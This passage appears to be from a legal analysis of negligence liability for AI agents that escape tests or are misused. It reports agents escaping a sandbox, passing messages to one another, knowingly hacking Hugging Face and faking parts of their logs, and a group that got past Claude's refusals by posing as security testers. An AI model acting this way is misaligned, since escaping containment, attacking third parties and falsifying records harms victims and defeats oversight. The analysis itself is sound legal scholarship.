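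Staged access, in which a developer releases a model to selected customers before the public, protects against misuse. It would not have helped Hugging Face, because no customer ordered that attack. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic now release some models to selected partners first. In November, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), announcing a pause in general releases of new frontier models until the company's misuse filters improve. Staged access costs a developer sales, but it lets defenders look for weaknesses before criminals can use the same model. If a model can break into well-defended systems, a jury might well think the lost sales a reasonable price.

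Delay is the most burdensome precaution if it applies to a developer's whole programme. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown.

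A jury considering the Hugging Face attack would not have to settle that argument, because the relevant delay was much shorter. Another week of investigation before the restart on 7 July might have uncovered the message board and the earlier escapes. By mid-August, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, which suggests it could have managed a similar pause in one set of tests. However, rules of evidence limit a claimant's use of later safety changes to prove earlier carelessness.

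### Industry custom and company policies

A developer may be negligent even if its rivals' precautions were no better. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost coal barges in a gale off the New Jersey coast, although radio forecasts had warned of bad weather. The only radios on board were the captains' own, and they did not work. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owner liable because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

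Following an industry's custom is therefore evidence of reasonable care, but not proof. Departing from a safety custom is likewise only evidence of negligence, though van der Merwe and colleagues call it strong evidence. OpenAI's monitors are uncomfortably similar to the captains' radios, since OpenAI used them on other work but not on these tests.

It is hard to say which safeguards are customary among AI developers. According to Axios, every major AI lab had reported cyber incidents by August. This may mean that such incidents were hard to prevent even for careful companies, or that the whole industry was taking too little care. Voluntary guidance, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, could help a jury decide whether a developer took reasonable care, but neither following nor ignoring it would settle that question.

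A developer's own safety policy can also be evidence of what it should have done. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, committed the company to pausing a model's development if the model presented a "Critical" risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then slowed Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

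A company's breach of its own safety policy can be evidence of negligence, but it does not prove negligence by itself. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a fatal collision with a police car, the California Supreme Court held that an employer's safety rules are admissible as evidence of what due care requires. Such rules carry weight because an employer usually knows its own risks best. But a company may hold itself to a higher standard than the law requires, and if every breach counted as negligence, developers would have good reason to write vague policies.

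The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies while assuring the public that it ran its tests under strict control and constant oversight. To use this as evidence of negligence, a claimant would have to identify a particular rule that OpenAI broke before the attack. OpenAI's handling of Astra in August is weak evidence for either side, since OpenAI says that Astra was not involved. Even full compliance with its policies would not be a complete defence, since OpenAI conceded in August that the growing risks of its models called for a broader approach than its current framework.

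### Statutes

A defendant's violation of a safety statute can help a claimant's case more than its violation of a custom or company policy. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if it broke a statute and caused an injury of the kind the statute was meant to prevent. The victim must also be someone the statute was meant to protect. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it acted as a reasonable person who wanted to obey the law would have. Courts in some other states treat such a violation as conclusive proof of breach of duty, a rule known as negligence per se.

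Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. A developer that ignores its framework may therefore break the law as well as its own policy. Ramakrishnan notes that the Act's catastrophic risks include a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which fits what happened to Hugging Face.

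Hugging Face would have difficulty relying on SB 53 because its loss was relatively small. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. OpenAI would argue that legislators were not trying to prevent much smaller break-ins, so the presumption of carelessness does not arise. A claimant could answer that a precaution against a billion-dollar cyberattack also protects the victims of smaller ones. No court appears to have ruled on this, and for an attack of this size, a breach of SB 53 is probably only evidence of negligence.

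New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027, too late to apply to the July attack. It requires large developers to implement written protocols against "critical harm". Ramakrishnan explains that critical harm can include conduct by a model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it. New York courts treat a breach of a state statute as negligence per se when the statute imposes a specific duty. A developer could argue that a duty to write and follow its own protocol is too open-ended to qualify. If a court agreed, the breach would again be only evidence of negligence.

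In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the scope of the reporting duty is uncertain because it depends on a single definition. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public store of software packages. It has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the intrusion into Australia's Medicare statistics service.

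Failing to report an attack cannot have caused that attack, though it might help cause the next one if a regulator would otherwise have intervened. The EU Act also excludes research and testing on a model before it reaches the market, so it may not have covered the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. In a California court, a breach of the Act would probably be, at most, evidence of what a careful developer could have done. In Europe, each country's law determines whether the breach helps a victim prove fault.

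Courts do not usually treat compliance with safety rules as enough to avoid liability, and Amodei argues that AI legislation should not change this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but thinks that liability alone cannot make AI safe. Amodei's position is notable because he heads a major developer, though he was proposing legislation and not conceding a lawsuit.

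### What developers can say in their defence

Removing a model's filters for testing can be the careful thing to do. A developer that tests only the filtered version does not learn what the model could do for someone who stole it or got round the filters, and might then release it with protections that are too weak. A developer could make this argument in England, where section 1 of the Compensation Act 2006 says a court may consider whether requiring a precaution would prevent or discourage a "desirable activity". An American jury can consider the same point as part of the burden of the precaution. But testing without filters makes a good sandbox more important.

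OpenAI also attributes the attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", in which very persistent agents faced impossible tasks and influenced one another through messages. It considers this the first known unauthorised attack by a collective of automated agents, and says its network controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. A jury should judge the company by that understanding if it was reasonable. But by July, OpenAI's staff had already seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission, so the combination was less unexpected than it would have been in April.

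The incidents at other laboratories show that containing agents was a common problem, but they give OpenAI limited support. Anthropic's and Meta's agents used connections left open by mistake. OpenAI can fairly say that its barrier was harder to get through, but its rivals can say that they had received no warnings like those OpenAI's staff saw in May and June.

### Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine

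A victim may be unable to show which precaution the developer left out, because the industry holds the evidence and most of the expertise. Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction doctrine for such cases. The model's behaviour would be enough evidence of breach to take the case to a jury if it closely resembled a person committing a serious crime or an intentional tort, such as assault or fraud, or if it clearly violated a legitimate expectation of safety. The jury could then find for the victim without an expert explaining what the developer did wrong.

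Under an old negligence doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", courts can infer carelessness from the accident itself. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from the upper floor of an English warehouse onto a man in the street. He could not say how it had happened, but the court allowed his claim because barrels do not usually fall out of warehouses unless somebody has been careless. Many American states apply a similar rule to products that plainly malfunction.

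Traditional versions of *res ipsa* require the defendant to have had exclusive control over whatever caused the injury. Ramakrishnan thinks control does little to distinguish careful AI developers from careless ones, and prefers a version based on whether accidents of this type ordinarily result from negligence. That seems right for released models. But the traditional version fits a developer's own test rather well, because the developer runs the agents and the sandbox. Hugging Face might be able to rely on existing law if it could persuade a court that agents do not ordinarily escape from carefully run tests.

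The practical argument for the proposal is that potential expert witnesses may have reasons to avoid testifying against developers. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the leading developers founded many of the independent organisations that test AI models, and make up much of their staff. Some of these experts may still have shares in their old companies. Their organisations also depend on developers' voluntary cooperation for access to models, and testifying for a victim could put that access at risk. Academics also have reasons to stay on good terms with the industry.

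The developer could still win under the doctrine by persuading the jury that its precautions were reasonable, so the proposal does not impose liability on developers who took due care. But it assumes that seriously wrongful behaviour by a model usually means its developer was careless, and nobody has established that for AI. If careful developers' models also sometimes break into strangers' computers, a break-in is weaker evidence of carelessness than a falling barrel.

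The attack on Hugging Face qualifies easily, because some of the agents recognised that they were attacking an outside company without permission. The attacks by Anthropic's agents would be harder cases, because those agents mostly thought that their targets were part of the exercise, and a person who honestly made that mistake might not be guilty of hacking. The victims of those attacks would do better to argue that people outside a company are entitled to expect that its tests will not reach them.

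Attacks ordered by a user are even more awkward for the doctrine. A model that breaks into a bank on a criminal's instructions has done something that would be a crime if a person did it, but it has not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. If the doctrine covered such attacks, every successful evasion of a developer's filters could lead to a jury trial, however good the filters were. Courts could avoid this by limiting the doctrine to attacks that no user requested.

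## Who caused the harm when the system or a user made the choice?

A developer that left out a reasonable safeguard is liable only if the omission caused the victim's loss. Causation has two parts. The omission is a factual cause if the safeguard would have prevented the loss. The loss is within the scope of liability, also called proximate cause, if it came from one of the risks that made the omission careless. A developer that blames the system's choice, or a criminal user's, is mostly disputing the scope of liability.

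### Would the safeguard have prevented the attack?

Whether OpenAI caused the attack on Hugging Face depends on which safeguard the claimant says it should have used. A claim that OpenAI should have repaired the June flaw in Artifactory sooner would probably fail, because OpenAI blocked that flaw before the restart and the agents found another. The claimant would have a much stronger case arguing that OpenAI should have cut the connection to Artifactory, because that would have closed the agents' main way out.

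It is harder to say what would have happened if the on-call staff had stopped the hacking test on 27 June. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from later runs, so stopping this one would have helped only if it had led someone to investigate properly and then postpone or redesign the July tests. In *State Department of State Hospitals v. Superior Court* (2015), the department had used one evaluator instead of the required two to assess a sex offender, who killed a woman four days after his release. The California Supreme Court rejected her sister's claim, largely because a second evaluation would have kept him locked up only if several other people had then made particular decisions. At OpenAI, those decisions would at least all have been made within one company, but a jury would still need evidence of what its staff would have done.

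The May escapes may also have contributed by affecting what the model learned. According to OpenAI, the research agents that devised July's message board had been in training while an unintended message board and internet access were available through Artifactory. If that experience taught the model to look for such routes, closing them in May might have made the model less dangerous and the sandbox safer. OpenAI does not say the model learned this, and a claimant would need an expert to test the idea.

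If the same weak sandbox let all of a developer's agents out, the fact that no single agent was necessary to the attack is little defense. Causation is a more serious problem if two developers' agents independently wipe the same server on the same night, because each developer could say that the loss would have happened anyway. California courts avoid that result by treating each cause as a substantial factor if it would have been enough alone. English courts sometimes accept proof that a defendant's fault materially contributed to the damage. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce added this approach to its final statement, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026).

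### When the agent makes the choice

The Restatement illustrates scope of liability with a hunter who hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it on her foot and breaks a toe. The hunter is not liable for the broken toe, because what made handing her the gun careless was the risk that it would go off. Similarly, suppose an engineer hurrying in to repair Artifactory on the night of 4 July had run somebody over. The weak sandbox would be a factual cause of the accident, but the accident would be outside the scope of liability because it isn't the kind of harm a sandbox is meant to prevent. A break-in at another company is that kind of harm, so it is within the scope.

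OpenAI could still argue that the agents' decision to attack was a superseding cause, a later event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. Courts have usually applied that term only to extraordinary events and to deliberate human acts that nobody could have expected. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983), a car left a Los Angeles street and hit a phone booth. Charles Bigbee, who was inside, saw it coming but could not open the door. The companies responsible for the booth blamed the driver, but the California Supreme Court let the claim continue because a car hitting the booth was one of the dangers they may have carelessly created through its location and door. By the same reasoning, an agent's decision to break out cannot excuse a developer whose fault was failing to contain it.

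Some scholars think nobody is responsible when an autonomous system causes harm. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, traces this "responsibility gap" to Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that manufacturers cannot fairly be held responsible for learning machines they can neither predict nor control. Krook writes mainly about crime. The gap is narrower in negligence, because a developer can be careless in how it runs an unpredictable system, and the unpredictability may even be a reason to use a better sandbox.

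### What section 1714.46 changes

California has also addressed the argument by statute. Section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, enacted through the bill AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under FindLaw's text of the *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not assert "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The section applies to civil claims, according to Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

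The defence that an AI system itself caused the harm was already rare. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) records no case in which it had succeeded and gives one example of a defendant trying it, in Canada. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him 812 Canadian dollars.

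TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that the bill might prevent a company from presenting any evidence about its AI system. Legislators amended it in September 2025, and the final version expressly preserves other affirmative defences, evidence about causation or foreseeability, and evidence that somebody else was partly at fault. OpenAI could not defend itself by arguing that the agents, rather than the company, chose to attack, but it could argue that a reasonable developer would not have expected agents to combine unknown flaws and break into another company. Those arguments rely on many of the same facts, so judges will probably have to decide statement by statement what an expert witness may tell the jury.

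The section creates no duty of care and does not make developers automatically liable. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) notes that claimants must still establish every element of their claims. The defence that the section removes has no known successes, so it cannot have been stopping many claimants from winning, although the Senate Appropriations Committee thought that removing it might help more of them win. The section lists evidence on causation and foreseeability under "affirmative defense", a term for defences that the defendant has to prove, so a claimant might argue that the burden of proof has moved to the developer. That would be a large change to make by implication, and the Judiciary Committee's analysis suggests otherwise.

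No court appears to have interpreted the section yet, but a pending lawsuit relies on it. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued in September, alleging that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime law. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The section may not be enough for LASST's case. The computer-crime provision covers a defendant who "knowingly" gains access without permission, and stopping OpenAI from blaming its agents does not prove that OpenAI knew what they were doing. The section also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", but the agents' direct victim was Hugging Face. The harm LASST claims for itself is the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing people about the attack.

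### When a user orders the attack

A developer has a better chance of arguing that a superseding cause led to the harm when a user misused the system than when the system acted on its own, because the law recognises a human's choice but not an AI system's. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a good test of this argument. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to spy on roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

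The operators chose the targets, and Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It looked for weaknesses, wrote attack code, tried stolen credentials and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. The operators had persuaded Claude to help by claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences. They also divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

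If one of the hacked organisations sued Anthropic, Anthropic might reply that a state-backed group could have broken in without Claude, especially since the group relied mostly on ordinary open-source hacking tools. But Anthropic's report describes AI agents doing the work of entire teams of experienced hackers, so the group might not have had time to attack everyone on its list without them. Either way, the correct comparison is between what happened and what would have happened in the same campaign with the missing safeguard in place. At its peak, the group was making thousands of requests, several every second, which is faster than any human hacker could work. An alarm triggered by that speed might have protected an organisation attacked later, but not one hacked before the alarm could go off.

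The scope argument is weaker for Anthropic. It trains Claude to refuse harmful requests and watches for misuse because criminals might use the model to hack. It had also identified an earlier group of intrusions in June 2025, in which people directed Claude much more closely. If Anthropic carelessly omitted a safeguard against hacking, a hacker's crime would be the risk that made the omission careless, so it would not break the chain of causation. Anthropic could better argue that it owed these victims no duty, which is a separate and disputed question, or that its safeguards were reasonable. It detected the campaign, and over the next ten days it banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations.

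A user's crime is more likely to break the chain of causation when the missing safeguard was meant to prevent a different kind of harm. Suppose a developer fails to check a stolen credit card, and the thief uses the account to hack a hospital. A proper check would have kept the thief out, so the failure is a factual cause of the attack. But card checks are meant to prevent payment fraud, so a court could well decide that the hospital's loss is outside the scope of the developer's liability.

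Users who trick a model into ignoring its restrictions do not change this analysis much. If the filters were as good as reasonable care required, the developer was not careless and the question of causation does not arise. The user's deception does not excuse unreasonably weak filters, because filters are partly meant to resist deception. The claimant still has to prove that better filters would have stopped this particular user. Checking customers' identities might expose an amateur who pretends to be a security tester, but an intelligence service can set up a convincing company to pass the check.

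Causation is harder to prove when a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who downloads them can retrain the model to remove its refusals. This is so well known that a developer could hardly call it an extraordinary event. Section 1714.46 also covers whoever modified the model. The developer's best argument is that the attacker would have downloaded a different model. This could defeat factual causation if several equally capable models were available, but not if the developer had just published the best hacking model anyone could download. A victim would therefore want to know which other models were available on the date of the attack.

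### Dividing the fault

More than one party can be responsible for the same attack. Since *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975), California juries have divided fault by percentage, and a victim's carelessness reduces the damages but does not defeat the claim. English law is similar. Pinsent Masons quotes the Taskforce's view that contributory negligence "can reduce but not extinguish liability for harm".

A testing contractor such as Irregular could bear a substantial share of the blame if it left a connection open. But Anthropic described its case as a misunderstanding between the two companies, which suggests that a jury would blame both. A company also does not always escape liability by hiring a contractor. Shoosmiths' *New tech old law part 2* gives the Taskforce's example of an NHS trust whose diagnostic AI harms a patient. The trust cannot avoid liability by blaming the developer, though it can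 seek a contribution from the developer.

The supplier of faulty software is a less promising target. An unknown flaw does not by itself show carelessness, since nearly all software has unknown flaws. JFrog, which supplies Artifactory, could also argue that OpenAI used the product for a job it was not built to do. Wijk and colleagues understand that Artifactory was not explicitly designed to stop users from communicating with each other through it.

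OpenAI would probably point to Hugging Face's security too. Its technical report describes a Hugging Face server that disclosed production credentials when it processed a specially constructed dataset. Some Hugging Face users had also left their credentials public, though that was not necessarily the company's fault. The California Attorney General argues that businesses should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. That is a fair point about who should bear most of the cost, but a jury could still reduce the damages if the victim had neglected precautions that any careful company takes against ordinary hackers.

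No jury may ever divide the fault for the July attack, because Hugging Face's chief executive has said he has no plans to sue, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. So take an invented case. A contractor sets up a test with a connection that should have been closed, and the developer does not check it. An agent gets out through a flaw that the software supplier knew about and was slow to fix. It then breaks into a company that had ignored an urgent security update for months, causing $2 million in repair costs and lost business. A jury might divide the loss like this:

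| Party | Failure | Share of fault | Share of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Ran the agent without checking the connection or monitoring the test | 65% | $1,300,000 |
| Testing contractor | Left the connection open | 15% | $300,000 |
| Software supplier | Delayed fixing a known flaw | 5% | $100,000 |
| Victim | Ignored the security update | 15% | $300,000 |

California makes each defendant liable for all of the victim's recoverable economic loss, so the victim can collect the full $1.7 million from the developer. The developer can then seek $300,000 from the contractor and $100,000 from the supplier, unless their contracts provide otherwise. If the contractor is bankrupt, the developer and the supplier split the contractor's $300,000 in proportion to their own fault, so the developer pays about $279,000 of it and the supplier about $21,000. Each defendant pays only for its own share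 of non-economic losses, such as pain and distress, but a hacked company will rarely have any.

This rule is especially hard on developers in misuse cases. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a man assaulted a customer in a bar's car park. The jury assigned 75 per cent of the fault to the attacker, 20 per cent to the bar and 5 per cent to the victim. If a jury divided fault the same way between a hacker, a developer and a hacked company, the developer could have to pay 95 per cent of the company's economic loss, because the hacker is likely to be in another country or impossible to identify.

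The agent itself would probably bear no percentage of the fault. Section 1714.46 still allows evidence about the fault of "any other person or entity", but an AI system is not a legal person. A developer might try to call it an entity, as Air Canada did with its chatbot, but accepting that argument would bring back the defence that the section abolished.

### Reading the logs

Juries have no formula for choosing these percentages. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes dividing fault by reading the log of what the user asked for and what the agent did. A court would find the harmful step, then check whether a person had set the overall objective and whether the logged steps connected that objective to the harm. It would also check whether the agent had permission for the harmful step and whether the agent had crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation.

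One of Yao's examples is a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Because the agent chose how to pursue the user's goal, Yao would place responsibility mainly on whoever let it make such commitments without asking, unless the user had knowingly given it authority to spend. If an agent abandons the user's goal altogether, which Yao calls autonomous drift, the user is not responsible and the developer is liable for a defective product.

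The method is useful when an innocent user and a developer blame each other, but less useful against criminals. Yao wants agents to obtain confirmation before they do anything that affects third parties. This protects the user from the agent, but it protects third parties only if the user is honest, and GTG-1002's operators were willing to approve the break-ins.

The method helps even less when agents act without an outside user, as they did in the Hugging Face attack. All four of Yao's examples involve a user or operator. OpenAI built the agents, set their objective and ran the test, so there was no separate user to share the fault. Yao's account of drift also borrows from the rule that an employer is not liable when an employee goes off on his own business. A developer that runs its own agents is in the employer's position, so the comparison could help it escape liability. Yao would then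 rely on product liability, which fits poorly with a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

The logs may be unreliable. The agents in the attack often acted on one another's messages, so one agent's log may not be enough to explain why it did something. Yao accepts that logs will become more complicated when agents work together, and that the company most likely to be sued usually controls the logs. Yao proposes that courts draw conclusions against a company whose logs are missing or self-serving. But Wijk and colleagues found that some of the agents had faked parts of their own records, and Yao's proposal would not solve that problem.

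## Who can sue, and for which losses?

How fault is divided matters only if the victim can recover its loss. A developer probably owes a duty of care during its own tests, but that duty covers injury to people and damage to tangible property. Cyberattacks more often cause purely financial losses, such as wasted staff time, lost business and investigation expenses, which negligence law usually does not compensate.

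### The economic loss rule

In October 2015, gas began leaking from an underground storage site in Los Angeles. Thousands of residents moved away during the leak, which lasted nearly four months, and local businesses that had lost customers sued the gas company. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court rejected their claims, even though the losses were foreseeable, because it found no sensible way to limit who could sue. If a shop could sue for lost sales, its suppliers and laid-off staff might sue too, and so might the businesses where those staff used to spend their wages.

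A loss is purely financial in this sense if it does not follow from an injury to the claimant or physical damage to the claimant's property. English courts have a similar rule, which the Court of Appeal applied in *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973) after contractors carelessly cut the power cable to a steel factory. The court let the factory recover £368 for the metal that spoiled in its furnace and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal, but not another £1,767 for the four batches it could have melted before the power came back.

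If an agent ruins a hospital's scanner by tampering with its controls, the hospital can sue the developer for the scanner and for the income lost while it is broken. If the agent only copies the hospital's files, the hospital may spend more than that on investigators and lawyers and still recover nothing in negligence.

The main exception is a special relationship, which here usually means that the defendant was carrying out a transaction intended to benefit the claimant. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), a county hired a contractor to renovate the part of an airport building where a restaurant rented space. The contractor finished late, and the California Supreme Court allowed the restaurant to sue for its lost profits. OpenAI ran its hacking test for its own purposes, so this exception does not cover Hugging Face.

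Hugging Face's better argument rests on the reason for the rule. The gas company's leak reduced the shops' income only through its effect on their customers, whereas OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's own servers. A court could allow claims by the owners of systems that an agent enters and still refuse claims by their customers and suppliers. But the rule depends on the type of loss, not on how directly the defendant caused it, so Hugging Face would be asking the court to extend the law.

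### Data as property

A claimant could avoid the rule by persuading a court that data is property and that the attack damaged it. In *Kremen v. Cohen* (2003), a federal appeals court applying California law held that an internet domain name was property and that its owner could sue the registrar that had handed it to a fraudster. But in *Ward General v. Employers Fire* (2003), a California appeal court held that an insurer did not have to pay for a database its customer had lost through an operator's mistake, because losing data without damage to anything tangible was not a "direct physical loss". That decision interpreted an insurance policy, so it does not settle the question for negligence.

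The argument works best when an agent deletes or scrambles data, since the owner then has less than before, whereas copying leaves the original intact. This is a problem for Hugging Face because its employee Adrien Carreira told Fortune that every destructive command the agent sent to the company's cloud systems was only a simulation. The company also found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

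Lost staff time is even harder to treat as property damage. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel employee, sent six rounds of emails criticising the company to thousands of its staff. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court held 4–3 that he had not wrongfully interfered with Intel's computers, because the emails neither damaged them nor impaired how they worked. The court did not count the time employees spent on the emails as harm to the computers. But Hamidi had not breached any security, and an agent that takes over a server affects it more seriously than an unwanted email does.

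Individuals may have more success than companies with negligence claims. In the *Solara Medical Supplies* litigation (2020), a federal judge in California let customers continue a negligence claim after a data breach because they alleged lost time and anxiety, which the judge did not consider purely economic. A company pays for its employees' time, so its loss looks much more like an ordinary business expense.

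### The CFAA's civil claim

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, covers many of the losses that negligence law does not. Section 1030(g) lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue the violator for compensation or a court order. The claimant must also show one of five aggravating factors, such as a physical injury or a threat to public safety. Most companies use the factor that requires a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

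The Act defines loss to include the reasonable cost of responding to an attack, assessing the damage and restoring systems. Lost revenue counts if it results from an interruption of service. In a hypothetical case, two security engineers who each cost $100 an hour spend a 40-hour week tracing an agent's movements. The loss is $8,000, which passes the threshold even if the agent broke nothing. For most of the roughly 9,000 targets that Anthropic's research model only scanned, the loss would probably fall below the threshold.

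The obstacle is the developer's state of mind. The violations that could fit an intrusion require intentionally accessing a computer or knowingly sending it harmful code. A developer whose agents escape because of a weak sandbox has done neither, unless a court treats the agents' choices as the developer's. Congress also barred claims under section 1030(g) for "the negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware", so a victim cannot sue under that section merely because a developer designed a model badly. Running a test carelessly is arguably not design, but a claimant would still need to prove intentional access.

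California's hacking law, Penal Code section 502, covers losses more broadly. The owner of a computer or its data can recover the cost of checking whether an intruder altered anything, with no $5,000 minimum, and can also ask for lawyers' fees. But the violator must have acted "knowingly". Negligence is the easiest fault for Hugging Face to prove against OpenAI, but a negligence claim may not cover its loss. The hacking laws do cover it, but they require a state of mind that OpenAI may not have had.

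### Ramakrishnan's wider duty

Ramakrishnan would close this gap by changing negligence law. In one of his examples, a model repeatedly gets into a company's online database. It destroys nothing, but the company spends heavily to understand the threat and protect itself. Ramakrishnan thinks the model's conduct could violate the CFAA if the law treated the model as capable of violating it, yet tort law gives the company no remedy. He would have courts borrow from criminal law and the intentional torts. A developer would have to take reasonable care not to create and release agents whose behaviour would be a crime or an intentional tort if a comparable human did it.

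The developer would still be liable only if it had been careless. Ramakrishnan rejects a general duty to avoid causing financial loss, and even one to avoid enabling fraud. He imagines a programmer who teaches a young person to code, and the pupil then uses the skill to defraud people online. A general duty would make claims against the teacher routine, when they ought to be rare.

Some of his reasons for singling out AI developers are stronger than others. He argues that many developers have promised governments that they will guard against models of this kind, so they should not be able to deny responsibility now. This argument is weak, as he partly concedes, because a victim will seldom be able to show that it relied on the promise. He also notes that courts have been more willing to compensate financial loss when one side depends heavily on the other's care. That reason applies better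 to a person defrauded by a chatbot than to a technology company with its own security team.

His best argument is that the developer made the agent, including its tendency to do wrong. *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023) gives him some support. In that case, New York's highest court allowed a claim that an investment bank had carelessly supervised an employee who defrauded an outsider. The loss was purely financial, but the bank knew or should have known from the employee's past behaviour that he might commit fraud. OpenAI also had evidence of its agents' past behaviour, and a developer has far more influence over how an agent behaves than a bank has over an employee.

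Ramakrishnan mostly discusses released models, but his reasoning applies at least as well to an internal test, and he also mentions developers that lose control of a model. The more serious objection is that Congress considered careless software design and excluded it from the CFAA. That exclusion covers only suits under the CFAA, so a state court could still recognise the duty, but a cautious judge might leave the change to legislators. A California court that recognised the duty would also have to explain why the gas leak decision did not apply.

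### Three pending suits

All three pending California suits rely on the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. None gives negligence as its stated basis or asks for damages. Under the UCL, a violation of almost any other law can count as an unlawful practice. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice, and can obtain a court order or the return of money but not damages. The Attorney General does not have to show a loss and can also seek civil penalties.

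The first plaintiff was LASST, a nonprofit law group. Its suit appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems, according to a report cited in Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026). LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, is also one of the lawyers in the second suit, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*. California filed the third suit, which The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) dates to 16 November.

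| | LASST v. OpenAI | Four groups v. five developers | People v. OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed in San Francisco | 29 September 2026 | 12 November 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Plaintiff | LASST | Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI | The Attorney General, for the people of California |
| Defendant | OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | OpenAI |
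| Legal theory | UCL, based on unfair practices and violations of Penal Code section 502 | UCL | UCL and public nuisance |
| Remedy sought | Injunction and lawyers' fees | Injunction | Injunction, abatement of the nuisance, civil penalties and other equitable relief |
| Answer | OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" | Formal responses not due before mid-December | OpenAI says the state is singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab faces |
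| Latest step, early December | Complaint filed; no reported ruling | Complaint filed; no reported ruling | Complaint filed; no reported ruling |

The four groups' case is the most ambitious of these and may be the hardest to win. The groups allege that developers know they cannot reliably control their systems. Much of their evidence is what the companies and their executives have said about the dangers. They cite, for example, a stock market filing in which Anthropic reportedly warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, but a warning like that gives only very general notice of the danger.

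The groups begin with four incidents besides the Hugging Face attack: an attempt to hack a university's digital library, the intrusion into an Australian health database, a false report to the Philadelphia police, and access to Georgia vote data behind a paywall. The press reports they cite attribute the first two to OpenAI's agents and the others to Anthropic's. Google, Meta and SpaceX will presumably object that they weren't involved in any of the four. Meta has, however, disclosed an intrusion of its own.

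### LASST's standing

OpenAI's agents did not attack LASST, so its case depends on whether the dozens of hours its staff diverted to briefing people about the attack count as lost money or property. The complaint mentions three such briefings, according to Bot Mutiny.

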